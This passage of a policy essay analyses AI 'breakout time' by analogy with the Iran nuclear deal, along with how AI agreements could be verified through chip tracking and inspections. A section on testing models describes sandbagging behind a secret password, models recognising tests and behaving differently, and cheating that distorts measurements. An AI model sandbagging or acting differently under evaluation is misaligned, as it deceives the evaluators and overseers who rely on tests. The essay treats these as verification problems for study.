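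The choice of one year was political. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the Obama White House, wrote that it was meant to allow enough time for an international response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes him and traces how the breakout time later shrank. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by May 2025 American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

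### The warning margin

A year of breakout time helps a rival only if the rival can detect the attempt and stop it within that year. The warning margin is breakout time minus the time the rival needs to detect the attempt, decide and respond. Heinonen similarly described the necessary breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time.

He estimated that inspectors would detect an open violation within about two weeks, and that the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to conceal the violation, laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months, and confirming the result at least one more. If other governments then needed six months to respond effectively, a breakout time of 12 months would leave a margin of about five months for an open violation and three for a concealed one. With a breakout time of eight months, the response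 to a concealed violation would come a month too late.

A state can also reduce the margin gradually. Heinonen called this "creep-out" and pointed to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, which had stayed above the agreed level under an interim deal, though no single step looked like a rush to build a bomb.

### Why the nuclear figure can be calculated

Analysts can calculate nuclear breakout time because the physics of enrichment is well understood. The work required does not depend on how clever the engineers are, and the United States reportedly kept its own set of Iran's first-generation centrifuges to test its assumptions. Inspectors can also weigh the uranium stockpile and count the centrifuges. Finally, analysts share an endpoint, the IAEA's standard figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one weapon. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright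 and Burkhard could therefore estimate Iran's breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

Such precision depends on familiar machines. By June 2020 Iran was also using advanced centrifuges with a shorter public record, and the Arms Control Association gave a range of three to six months for breakout. Breakout time also covers only producing the material for one bomb. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year for the other steps in building a weapon, though it could do some of that work while producing the material. And the one-year breakout estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, but American intelligence had long thought it more likely to use secret ones.

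### An AI breakout calculation

An AI version of the calculation needs a unit of progress, such as effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold requires 30 times the effective compute of a state's best model today. Nobody knows the real number.

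The growth rates have better support. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected published estimates of them. The computing power used for training has grown four to five times a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. Estimates of algorithmic progress include 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. With computing power growing 5 times a year and algorithms improving 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year, and a 30-fold increase takes

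12 × ln(30) / ln(15) ≈ 15 months.

But this forecast assumes business as usual, while breakout time assumes that the state tries as hard as it can. The state could start by diverting chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 to train the models it released. The rest went to experiments. A company in that position could in principle increase its training compute tenfold at once by putting everything into one training run. The remaining threefold increase would take about 5 months at the same growth rates.

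| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 5 times a year, algorithms improve 3 times | 15 times | 15 months |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | 50 times | 10 months |
| Algorithms improve 60 times a year | 300 times | 7 months |
| First row, after a tenfold jump from diverted chips | 15 times | 5 months |
| The same jump, but algorithms stop improving | 5 times | 8 months |
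| The same jump, and algorithms improve 60 times a year | 300 times | 2 months |

The rate of 60 is hypothetical and represents a program in which AI has greatly accelerated research. It is six times the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a company that stopped its experiments during a diversion might also stop improving its algorithms. The fifth row allows for this. The table excludes the weeks or months that the final training run would take.

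The results range from 2 to 15 months even though every row has the same endpoint. If the threshold were 300 times today's effective compute instead of 30, the first row would rise from 15 months to about 25. Even if a state that assured its rival it was 15 months away might be honest and well informed, the rival could still reasonably prepare for five months. The estimate that matters most for a preventive attack is also the hardest to check, because it depends on how the state would use its chips in an emergency.

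### What a rival can observe

A rival making the same calculation from outside has less information. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers identifies four problems with observing another country's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are poor proxies for progress, which also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data.
- Progress may come in spurts that are too fast for intelligence agencies.
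- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories that develop leading models.
- Spying can itself cause escalation, because an agency that monitors a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

His example of a poor proxy is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. R1 had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms. In the calculation above, American analysts would have estimated the growth of China's computing power fairly well but underestimated the improvement in its algorithms. The case shows that outsiders can miss a gain in efficiency, but R1 was not far ahead of everyone else's systems, so it doesn't show that they would miss one that was.

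Of the other problems, a spurt of progress narrows the warning margin by shortening breakout time, and having more sites to watch narrows it by delaying detection. Decentralization seems less serious if the final step still needs a huge data center, which satellites can see. Espionage may help a rival detect an attempt sooner, but the target will respond with more secrecy. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress in order to avoid sabotage. If they do, a rival will discount even truthful evidence that a program is far behind.

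Arnold uses a table to describe the dilemma of a government that has alarming but incomplete evidence. The version below follows his argument and adds the cases in which the government judges correctly.

| | The rival is close to superintelligence | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| The government waits | False negative: the rival may gain lasting dominance | Correct restraint: nothing happens, and better evidence may arrive |
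| The government attacks | The attack may stop or delay the rival, at the risk of retaliation | False positive: the government risks a war over a harmless program |

Breakout time helps a government in this position if even the shortest estimate is longer than the government needs to detect and stop an attempt. It can then wait without accepting a false negative. An estimate of "5 to 15 months" supports waiting if the government needs three months. If it needs eight, it still can't tell from the estimate whether waiting is safe.

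### How fast recursion would be

The calculation so far assumes steady growth rates, which might not hold during intelligence recursion, when AI systems take over the research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years and attribute the shorter estimate, days to weeks, to Abecassis. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis says only that some people find it plausible that recursion would be too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. He adds that a red line at the start of recursion leaves an extremely short distance between acceptable work, such as AI writing software, and a decisive advantage. A developer could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

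Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research is close to accelerating by itself. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. This loop can weaken because each discovery tends to be harder to find than the last. They ask when the loop would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without more chips or people.

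The answer depends on whether the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The third, how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

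Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive, whereas studies had found no clear benefit 16 index points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. The engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the true figure lower. But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, so the recent return could be higher. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent return would be about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

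On this evidence, recursion lasting days to weeks does not look imminent, though it could happen later. Breakout could still be fast, because a state can also add chips. But the finding weakens the assumption that fully automating research would by itself cause an explosion. Automated research could slow down if the difficulty of making new discoveries rose quickly enough, or if experiments had to wait for computing power.

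Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route and adds a limit on speed. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. Improvements amplify when the number is above 1, but the length of the cycle limits how fast, however much computing power a developer adds. If the number is 2 and building, testing and deploying a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. Recursion in days to weeks would need cycles of a few days or a far higher reproduction number.

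This favors Hendrycks and Khoja as long as new models take months to train. But automated researchers might shorten the cycle, for instance by improving the software around a model without training a new one. In Burtsev's model, research can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and extra spending alone can produce rapid progress. A rival watching benchmark scores could therefore miss the change or mistake the effect of spending for it. Laboratories that share discoveries could also become self-amplifying as a group when none of them would be alone, so inspecting each laboratory separately might not reveal the change.

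The table below shows how the speed of recursion affects the warning margin, assuming that a rival needs three months to detect that a state has crossed a red line, decide what to do and respond.

| Time from the start of recursion to superintelligence | Margin if the red line is the start of recursion | Margin if the red line comes six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −2.5 months | 3.5 months |
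| Six months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Two years | 21 months | 27 months |

If recursion took two weeks, a government that waited for it to start would always be too late. It would have to attack a program that had not started recursion and might never do so. Even six months would be too short if, as Burtsev suggests, the early stages looked like ordinary progress and detection took four months longer. In both cases, an earlier red line would restore the time needed to act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that one may be necessary, and Abecassis proposes drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Abecassis disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about the speed of recursion, but all three would respond to fast recursion by setting the red line earlier.

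### Limits instead of estimates

The Iran deal removed capacity until even a cautious estimate of breakout time came to about a year, so no one had to take an estimate on trust. If an AI agreement similarly fixed the number of chips a state could use and left no spare ones to divert, a 30-fold increase in effective compute would have to come entirely from better algorithms.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Breakout time with diversion and growing computing power | Breakout time under the limit |
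|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 37 months |
| 10 times | 3 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 10 months |

The limit doesn't resolve the question of how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of breakout time under it are still far apart. But the shortest estimate with the limit is twice as long as the longest without it, so two governments with very different views could both conclude that they had time to wait. An unverified estimate from the state itself could not achieve this, because the rival would substitute its own figures.

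The result depends on limiting chips themselves, not just what their owners do with them. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium before the deal, which limited it to 6,104 installed centrifuges and 300 kilograms. A cap on the size of training runs that left every chip in place would be more like a promise to stop enriching while keeping all 19,000 centrifuges. MIRI's draft treaty falls in between, since it would slow secret cheating but leave existing chips available to a state that openly withdrew.

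That danger grows during a pause if the number of chips keeps rising. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the best AI systems on both sides stay frozen while installed computing power increases. The visible gap between the two sides does not change, but the trailing side would need less time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a state that could gain a tenfold jump from diverted chips at the start of a pause could gain a 33-fold jump a year later. In the earlier example, the larger jump would take the state past the threshold in a single training run, with no progress in algorithms.

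A breakout might still not be decisive. In one scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the state that is behind cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which has paused its work. The leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the paper's target level of AI first, in month 39.6. A government might tolerate such cheating if it feared only losing the race, but it would not if it also feared a brief period of inferiority.

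The same limits also provide less breakout time as knowledge accumulates. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that Iran could ship out uranium and remove centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from running advanced machines. The State Department said that a return to the deal's limits would no longer produce a full year of breakout time. Better algorithms would likewise weaken a limit on chips or the training cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The coalition's agency could lower the cap in response, but coalition members would have to accept tighter limits every few years.

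Breakout time can also shrink as an agreement nears its end. Some of the Iran deal's limits were scheduled to start expiring in January 2026, after which breakout time would have fallen even with full compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers who expect an agreement to expire can spend its last months preparing to race. For agreements that states can leave, it suggests a notice period long enough for the signatories to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit.

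*AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes modeling an AI pause on the Iran deal and argues that the deal collapsed for reasons largely unrelated to this part of its design. That may be true, but what followed should worry a state that hopes a long breakout time will protect it. In 2025, American intelligence agencies publicly assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June anyway, when its breakout time was under a week. This does not prove that the short breakout time caused the attack, but it does show that an assessment of a state's intentions may not protect it once it has the capacity. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that governments might use breakout estimates to justify a military strike.

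For AI, a limit that keeps breakout time long under every plausible estimate would therefore reassure a rival better than an estimate alone, as long as the limit covers chips, tightens as algorithms improve and does not end abruptly. It would do little about the use of secret facilities, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out", because a count of declared chips does not include hidden ones.

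### Evidence that would narrow the range

Much of the missing data already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Burtsev's model also requires the length of a development cycle and the share of AI-generated improvements that pass testing and reach the next AI model. These figures would show whether a rate such as 60 times a year belongs in the table.

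Governments could also test the method on past AI progress. Analysts in both countries could use what outsiders knew about several AI programs in early 2025 to estimate how long each would need to reach a capability level it has since reached, then compare their estimates with the actual dates. Because none of those programs was run at maximum effort, the actual dates would give only an upper limit on how long a breakout could have taken. If the two groups' estimates came within about a month of each other, as nuclear analysts' estimates often can, an agreed breakout time for AI would be worth pursuing. If they differed by a factor of three, negotiators would do better to bargain over chips.

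The time a government needs to respond to a breakout is easier to measure than breakout time itself. Each government could run exercises in which one team starts a simulated breakout and another has to notice it, decide what to do and act. A government that consistently needed eight months would learn that a five-month breakout time is too short for it to respond, however accurate the estimate.

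## Whether a state can prove it has no near-threshold system

An estimate of breakout time starts from the best AI system a state has today and the chips it could use to build a better one. A rival will accept the estimate only if it believes the state's account of both. The state therefore has to show that its declared systems are weak and that it has no others. Inspectors can examine the declared systems but may not know where to look for undeclared ones.

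*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that it is harder for a state to prove it lacks an ability than to prove it has one. A state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, for example by exploding a nuclear weapon. To prove that it lacks one, it may have to supply a great deal of evidence of various kinds, and some doubt will remain.

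### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood explains how this distinction became important. For about 20 years, the agency concentrated on declared nuclear material at declared sites. In 1991, it became clear that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program elsewhere. Hans Blix, who then led the agency, later argued for a wider search by telling the story of a person who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

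Even now, the agency does not claim to prove that a state has no secret program. Its most favorable verdict, the "broader conclusion," is that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* says this means the agency has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. In 2024, the agency reached this verdict for 75 of the 137 states that had given it wider access under an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it vouched only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

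The IAEA has contrasted South Africa and North Korea, whose declarations it had to check for completeness. South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult investigation, which eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but became less cooperative as problems surfaced, and the agency could not determine whether its initial report was complete.

An AI declaration could fail in the same two ways. Suppose a state declares 500,000 AI chips and says its best model is far from the threshold. The declaration is incorrect if the model is stronger than the state says, or if the chips are secretly training a successor. It is incomplete if another 100,000 chips are training a better model in a tunnel. Even a perfect inspection of the declared chips might not reveal the undeclared ones.

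### What inspectors found in Iraq

In 2003, Iraq failed to reassure the United States even though it no longer had the weapons the American government said it feared. UN inspectors had returned on 27 November 2002 after four years away. In the next three months, UNMOVIC, the commission responsible for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, carried out more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites, according to a summary of its report on the news site Scoop. The IAEA carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites.

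Both organizations reported on 7 March 2003, at the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear-weapon programme". They had concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to import were probably for rockets, not centrifuges, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Blix, by then head of UNMOVIC, had found no evidence of the mobile laboratories or underground weapons facilities that intelligence agencies had described. His experts had found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq was destroying those missiles under supervision.

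But Blix could not account for all the anthrax, nerve agent and bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own in 1991. Iraq was excavating a disposal site, but even a full count of the bombs destroyed there would not show how many it had made. Blix told the Council that resolving the main remaining issues would take months. The American-led invasion began 13 days later. Rockwood notes that the IAEA turned out to be right about the nuclear program.

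Washington had understandable reasons not to be persuaded when inspectors found nothing. Intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq was moving weapons around in trucks, and if they were right, an empty building did not show that Iraq had no weapons. Iraq had also hidden a nuclear program from inspectors before. Washington also feared a large loss. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive was to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington expected to cause a large and rapid shift in the balance of power.

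Perhaps no inspection result would have prevented the Iraq War. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into a security school, which emphasizes fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which sees the war as an attempt to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, Iraq is a poor test of inspections, because fear of its weapons was not the main cause of the attack.

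Saddam Hussein also had reasons to leave some doubt. Harack and colleagues cite his concern that inspections in the 1990s would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that wanted to attack his regime. Many accounts add that he did not want Iran, which he had fought in the 1980s, to know how weak he was. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer writes that both further revelations about old weapons programs and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would end.

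Some of the ambiguity may not have been deliberate. According to the Belfer Center's notice for *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar on this research, Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials still acted as if they had something to hide. A government that decides to be open about AI could likewise find that its laboratories and security services remain secretive.

Iraq made the mistake of destroying weapons in secret, and an AI developer could also make it by quietly deleting a dangerous model. Its government could not easily show later that nobody had kept a copy, because proving that data has not been copied is extremely difficult, as Harack and colleagues note. Keeping records and inviting witnesses would help, though some doubt would remain.

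### Looking for hidden chips

Inspectors can put an upper bound on the size of a secret AI project without finding it, because the number of AI chips is finite. The more chips they can account for, the fewer are left for undeclared work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough estimate based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave at most about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster.

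Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of how visible a facility would be with the H100 processing speed estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It assumes that larger clusters are as efficient as smaller ones.

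| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | What an outsider might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's cap | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 11 days | About 30 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 27 hours | About 3 years |
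| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult, but not impossible, to conceal | Under 3 hours | 16 weeks |

If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors mainly need to rule out clusters of tens of thousands of chips. But as algorithms improve, 10²⁵ FLOP might be enough within about four years. A cluster of 1,000 chips could perform that much computation in 16 weeks and would be far harder to find.

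Satellites work well for identifying large data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state actively conceals its chips, however, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

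Electricity records could reveal a large site, but a state might generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more. A state might also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily others could detect such a facility.

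New chips are easier to track than existing ones because almost all advanced processors come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. If this worked, a state could not add to its hidden stock, and inspectors would only have to find chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

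Human sources may reveal what satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible within a year. But people may refuse to be interviewed. Of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview privately in Iraq, only ten had accepted its terms by March 2003. AI researchers who feared their own government might be just as reluctant. Harack and colleagues would therefore combine interviews with technical checks rather than let an agreement depend on interviews alone.

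### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors have an easier task at declared data centers. They can count the chips, install cameras and return without notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, to make sure a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. To see what the chips are doing, inspectors could measure the chips' power use and the data passing between them. They could also make the developer record a digital fingerprint of its code and data. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches, preferably without exposing the developer's secrets.

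A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it into many small jobs, perhaps at different sites. Harack and colleagues think random checks would be enough to catch this. If a run consisted of 1,000 jobs, and inspectors checked one job in 200 and recognized any forbidden work they saw, the chance of missing all 1,000 would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Random checks work only for jobs that run on declared chips.

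| Method | What it helps to establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Correctness | Available now |
| Security features that some leading chips already have | Correctness | Partly available, but researchers still need to test them against sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Devices attached to networks and power supplies | Correctness | Perhaps several months of focused work, and longer for use on a large scale |
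| New security features inside chips | Correctness | Several years |
| Tracking of new chips | Completeness | Feasible now if the manufacturers' governments agree |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Completeness | Available now, but weak against small or concealed sites |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Both | Less than a year |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are similarly hopeful about monitoring known chips and least hopeful about finding hidden ones. More research into monitoring known chips would therefore do little by itself to reassure a rival that mainly fears a secret site.

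### Why tests cannot prove that a model is weak

Suppose a state gives a rival's testers its best declared model. Success on a task would show that the model can do it, but failure would show only that the model didn't do it with the testers' instructions, tools and time limit. Testers more skilled at eliciting its abilities might have gotten it to succeed. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a change of harness can matter.

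Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a developer that could run the model 10,000 times and recognize a correct answer might succeed about 300 times.

A threatened state, which benefits from low scores, could also train its model to perform badly unless the instructions contained a secret password. Harack and colleagues list this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges in testing models. They advise governments to keep parts of their tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but secret questions would not help if the model performed badly on a whole subject without the password. Testers might recover the hidden ability by training the model further, but they would need much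 deeper access than the state may want to give.

A model might also recognize a test and behave differently than in ordinary use, even if its developer did not intend this. The artificial setting or a familiar style of question could reveal that it is being tested. An honest government could then pass on a misleading result, because its own tests would have the same flaw. Cheating by the model can also make a measurement hard to interpret, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

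Testing only public models would miss the most important systems. Developers finish training a model before they release it, so they generally have unreleased systems stronger than their public ones. They may use these for their own research or hold them back because of safety concerns. A declaration that covered only public models could be correct and still omit the system a rival had reason to fear.

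A state that is far behind can therefore make a better case with evidence about its chips than with test scores. A low score may reflect a poor test, but strong evidence that the state had limited computing power for training makes every model it could have built less threatening, including any it has not declared. A breakthrough in algorithms could still undermine this evidence.

### What a clean inspection is worth

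Suppose a fearful state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a hidden near-threshold project, and that inspections would find such a project 70 percent of the time. Of 100 such rivals, 50 would have a hidden project, and inspectors would miss 15 of them. If the 50 rivals without one all passed, 65 would pass in total, and 15 of those, or 23 percent, would still be hiding a project. If the initial suspicion were 20 percent, 6 of the 86 rivals that passed, or 7 percent, would be hiding one.

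The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, since Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall probability of detection. The table shows the results at other rates.

| Chance of finding a hidden project | Suspicion left from 50 percent | Suspicion left from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent |
| 70 percent | 23 percent | 7 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent | 2 percent |
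| 96 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |

At a strike point of 0.4, every result in the table is low enough to prevent an attack. But a state that expects ruin may have a strike point of 0.04. Inspections that catch 70 percent of hidden projects would not reassure that state, even if its initial suspicion was only 20 percent. They would have to catch at least 83 percent, or about 96 percent if its initial suspicion was 50 percent.

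Repeating the inspections may not help. If each one had an independent 70 percent chance of finding a hidden project, three clean results would reduce a suspicion of 50 percent to under 3 percent. But suppose inspectors always find projects in ordinary buildings and never find those in deep tunnels, where 30 percent of hidden projects are. The second and third inspections would then miss the same projects as the first, and the suspicion would stay at 23 percent, where the first inspection left it. A different method, such as interviewing the tunnels' builders, would reduce the suspicion more than another visit.

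Inspections can also raise false alarms, for example over a suspicious purchase like Iraq's aluminum tubes. If 10 percent of harmless programs produced a false alarm, an alarm would increase a rival's suspicion from 20 percent to 64 percent. If the rival would attack at 64 percent but not at 20 percent, a harmless state that invited inspectors would run a 10 percent risk of provoking an attack, unless the rival waited for the inspectors to investigate further.

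Inspections may also discourage states from hiding a project at all, which these calculations leave out. Another essay on Duck of Minerva explains that inspectors effectively rule out the places where a secret weapons program would be cheapest. A state that still wanted one would have to pay more, so its promise not to build it would become more credible. If this reduced the initial suspicion from 20 to 10 percent, the same inspections, with a 70 percent detection rate, would lower it to about 3 percent, which is low enough to reassure even the state with a strike point of 0.04.

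Governments have demanded more proof when they had more to lose. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten their security. A state that expects a rival's AI to ruin it would have far more to lose, so even good inspections that find nothing may fail to reassure it.

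### How to test the inspectors

Governments could replace the assumed 70 percent with a measured figure by running practice searches with each other's inspectors or an ally's. One team would hide clusters of chips, or dummy sites with similar power and cooling equipment, and another would look for them. If the searchers found all of nine hidden sites, governments could conclude with 95 percent confidence that they would find at least 70 percent of similar ones. To show a rate of at least 96 percent with the same confidence, the searchers would have to find 74 out of 74. The hiding team would have to be as well funded and determined as a real government, or the measured rate would be too high.

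The same approach would work for tests of models. Developers could give inspectors a mixture of weak models and strong ones trained to appear weak, without saying which were which. If inspectors could not tell them apart, a low score would offer almost no reassurance. If inspectors could tell them apart only by retraining them, negotiators would know how much access to ask for.

The fearful state would still have to say in advance what result would satisfy it. UNMOVIC listed the unresolved issues and what Iraq could do to settle each one, but the list became available to Security Council members only in March 2003, less than two weeks before the war. Two governments negotiating over AI could agree on such a list before the first inspection, along with how much suspicion each would tolerate at the end. If one of them set a level too low for any inspection to achieve, the other would learn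 that it needed to reduce the feared loss as well as supply more evidence.

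## Whether disclosures would guide saboteurs

Inspections thorough enough to make a state's claims about its AI program believable would also reveal a great deal about the program to its rival. An inspector who checks a data center for hidden rooms learns its layout, and one who interviews researchers learns which of them are important. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the main obstacle to arms control in general. They argue that an agreement fails when monitoring good enough to prove compliance would also leave the monitored state too exposed to attack.

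### How monitoring can defeat an agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state can respond by attacking, building up its own forces, imposing sanctions or backing a coup. These responses are all wasteful, so both states would gain from a deal in which the first does not arm and the second rewards it. For the deal to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and attack.

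Suppose cheating is unattractive only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent, and the watching state will keep the deal only while an attack has less than a 50 percent chance of success. The table gives illustrative figures for two sites, one with few secrets besides the activity under inspection and one with many.

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting cheating | Attack's chance of success, few other secrets | Attack's chance of success, many other secrets |
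|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Sensors at the gates | 50% | 32% | 42% |
| Scheduled inspections | 70% | 36% | 58% |
| Inspections anywhere at any time | 95% | 46% | 85% |

Either sensors or scheduled inspections would support a deal at the site with few other secrets, but neither would at the site with many. Sensors there are safe but miss too much cheating, while scheduled inspections catch enough of it but make an attack worthwhile.

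Without the tradeoff, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could open up until any cheating was sure to be caught. But nobody can enforce the inspecting state's promise not to exploit what it sees. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, except that here it applies to the inspecting state.

If spies and satellites are good enough, states need no inspectors and the tradeoff does not arise. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of one before long. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty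 described its depleted military stocks.

Narrower inspections can sometimes verify compliance without revealing sensitive information. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own facilities. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles relied on more limited access. American negotiators had devised a sensor for one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

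These cases are good evidence that officials worried about the tradeoff, since they wrote about it at the time. They are weaker evidence that the tradeoff decided the outcome, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also cite secrecy as its objection. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a large role and argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible.

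By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the tradeoff should be severe for AI, for the same reasons that put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. Harack and colleagues call the tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. Their best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would leave fewer other secrets near a data center.

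### Attacks on inspected programs

Iraq and Iran both admitted inspectors to sites that other states later bombed. The question in each case is whether the attackers learned anything from the inspections.

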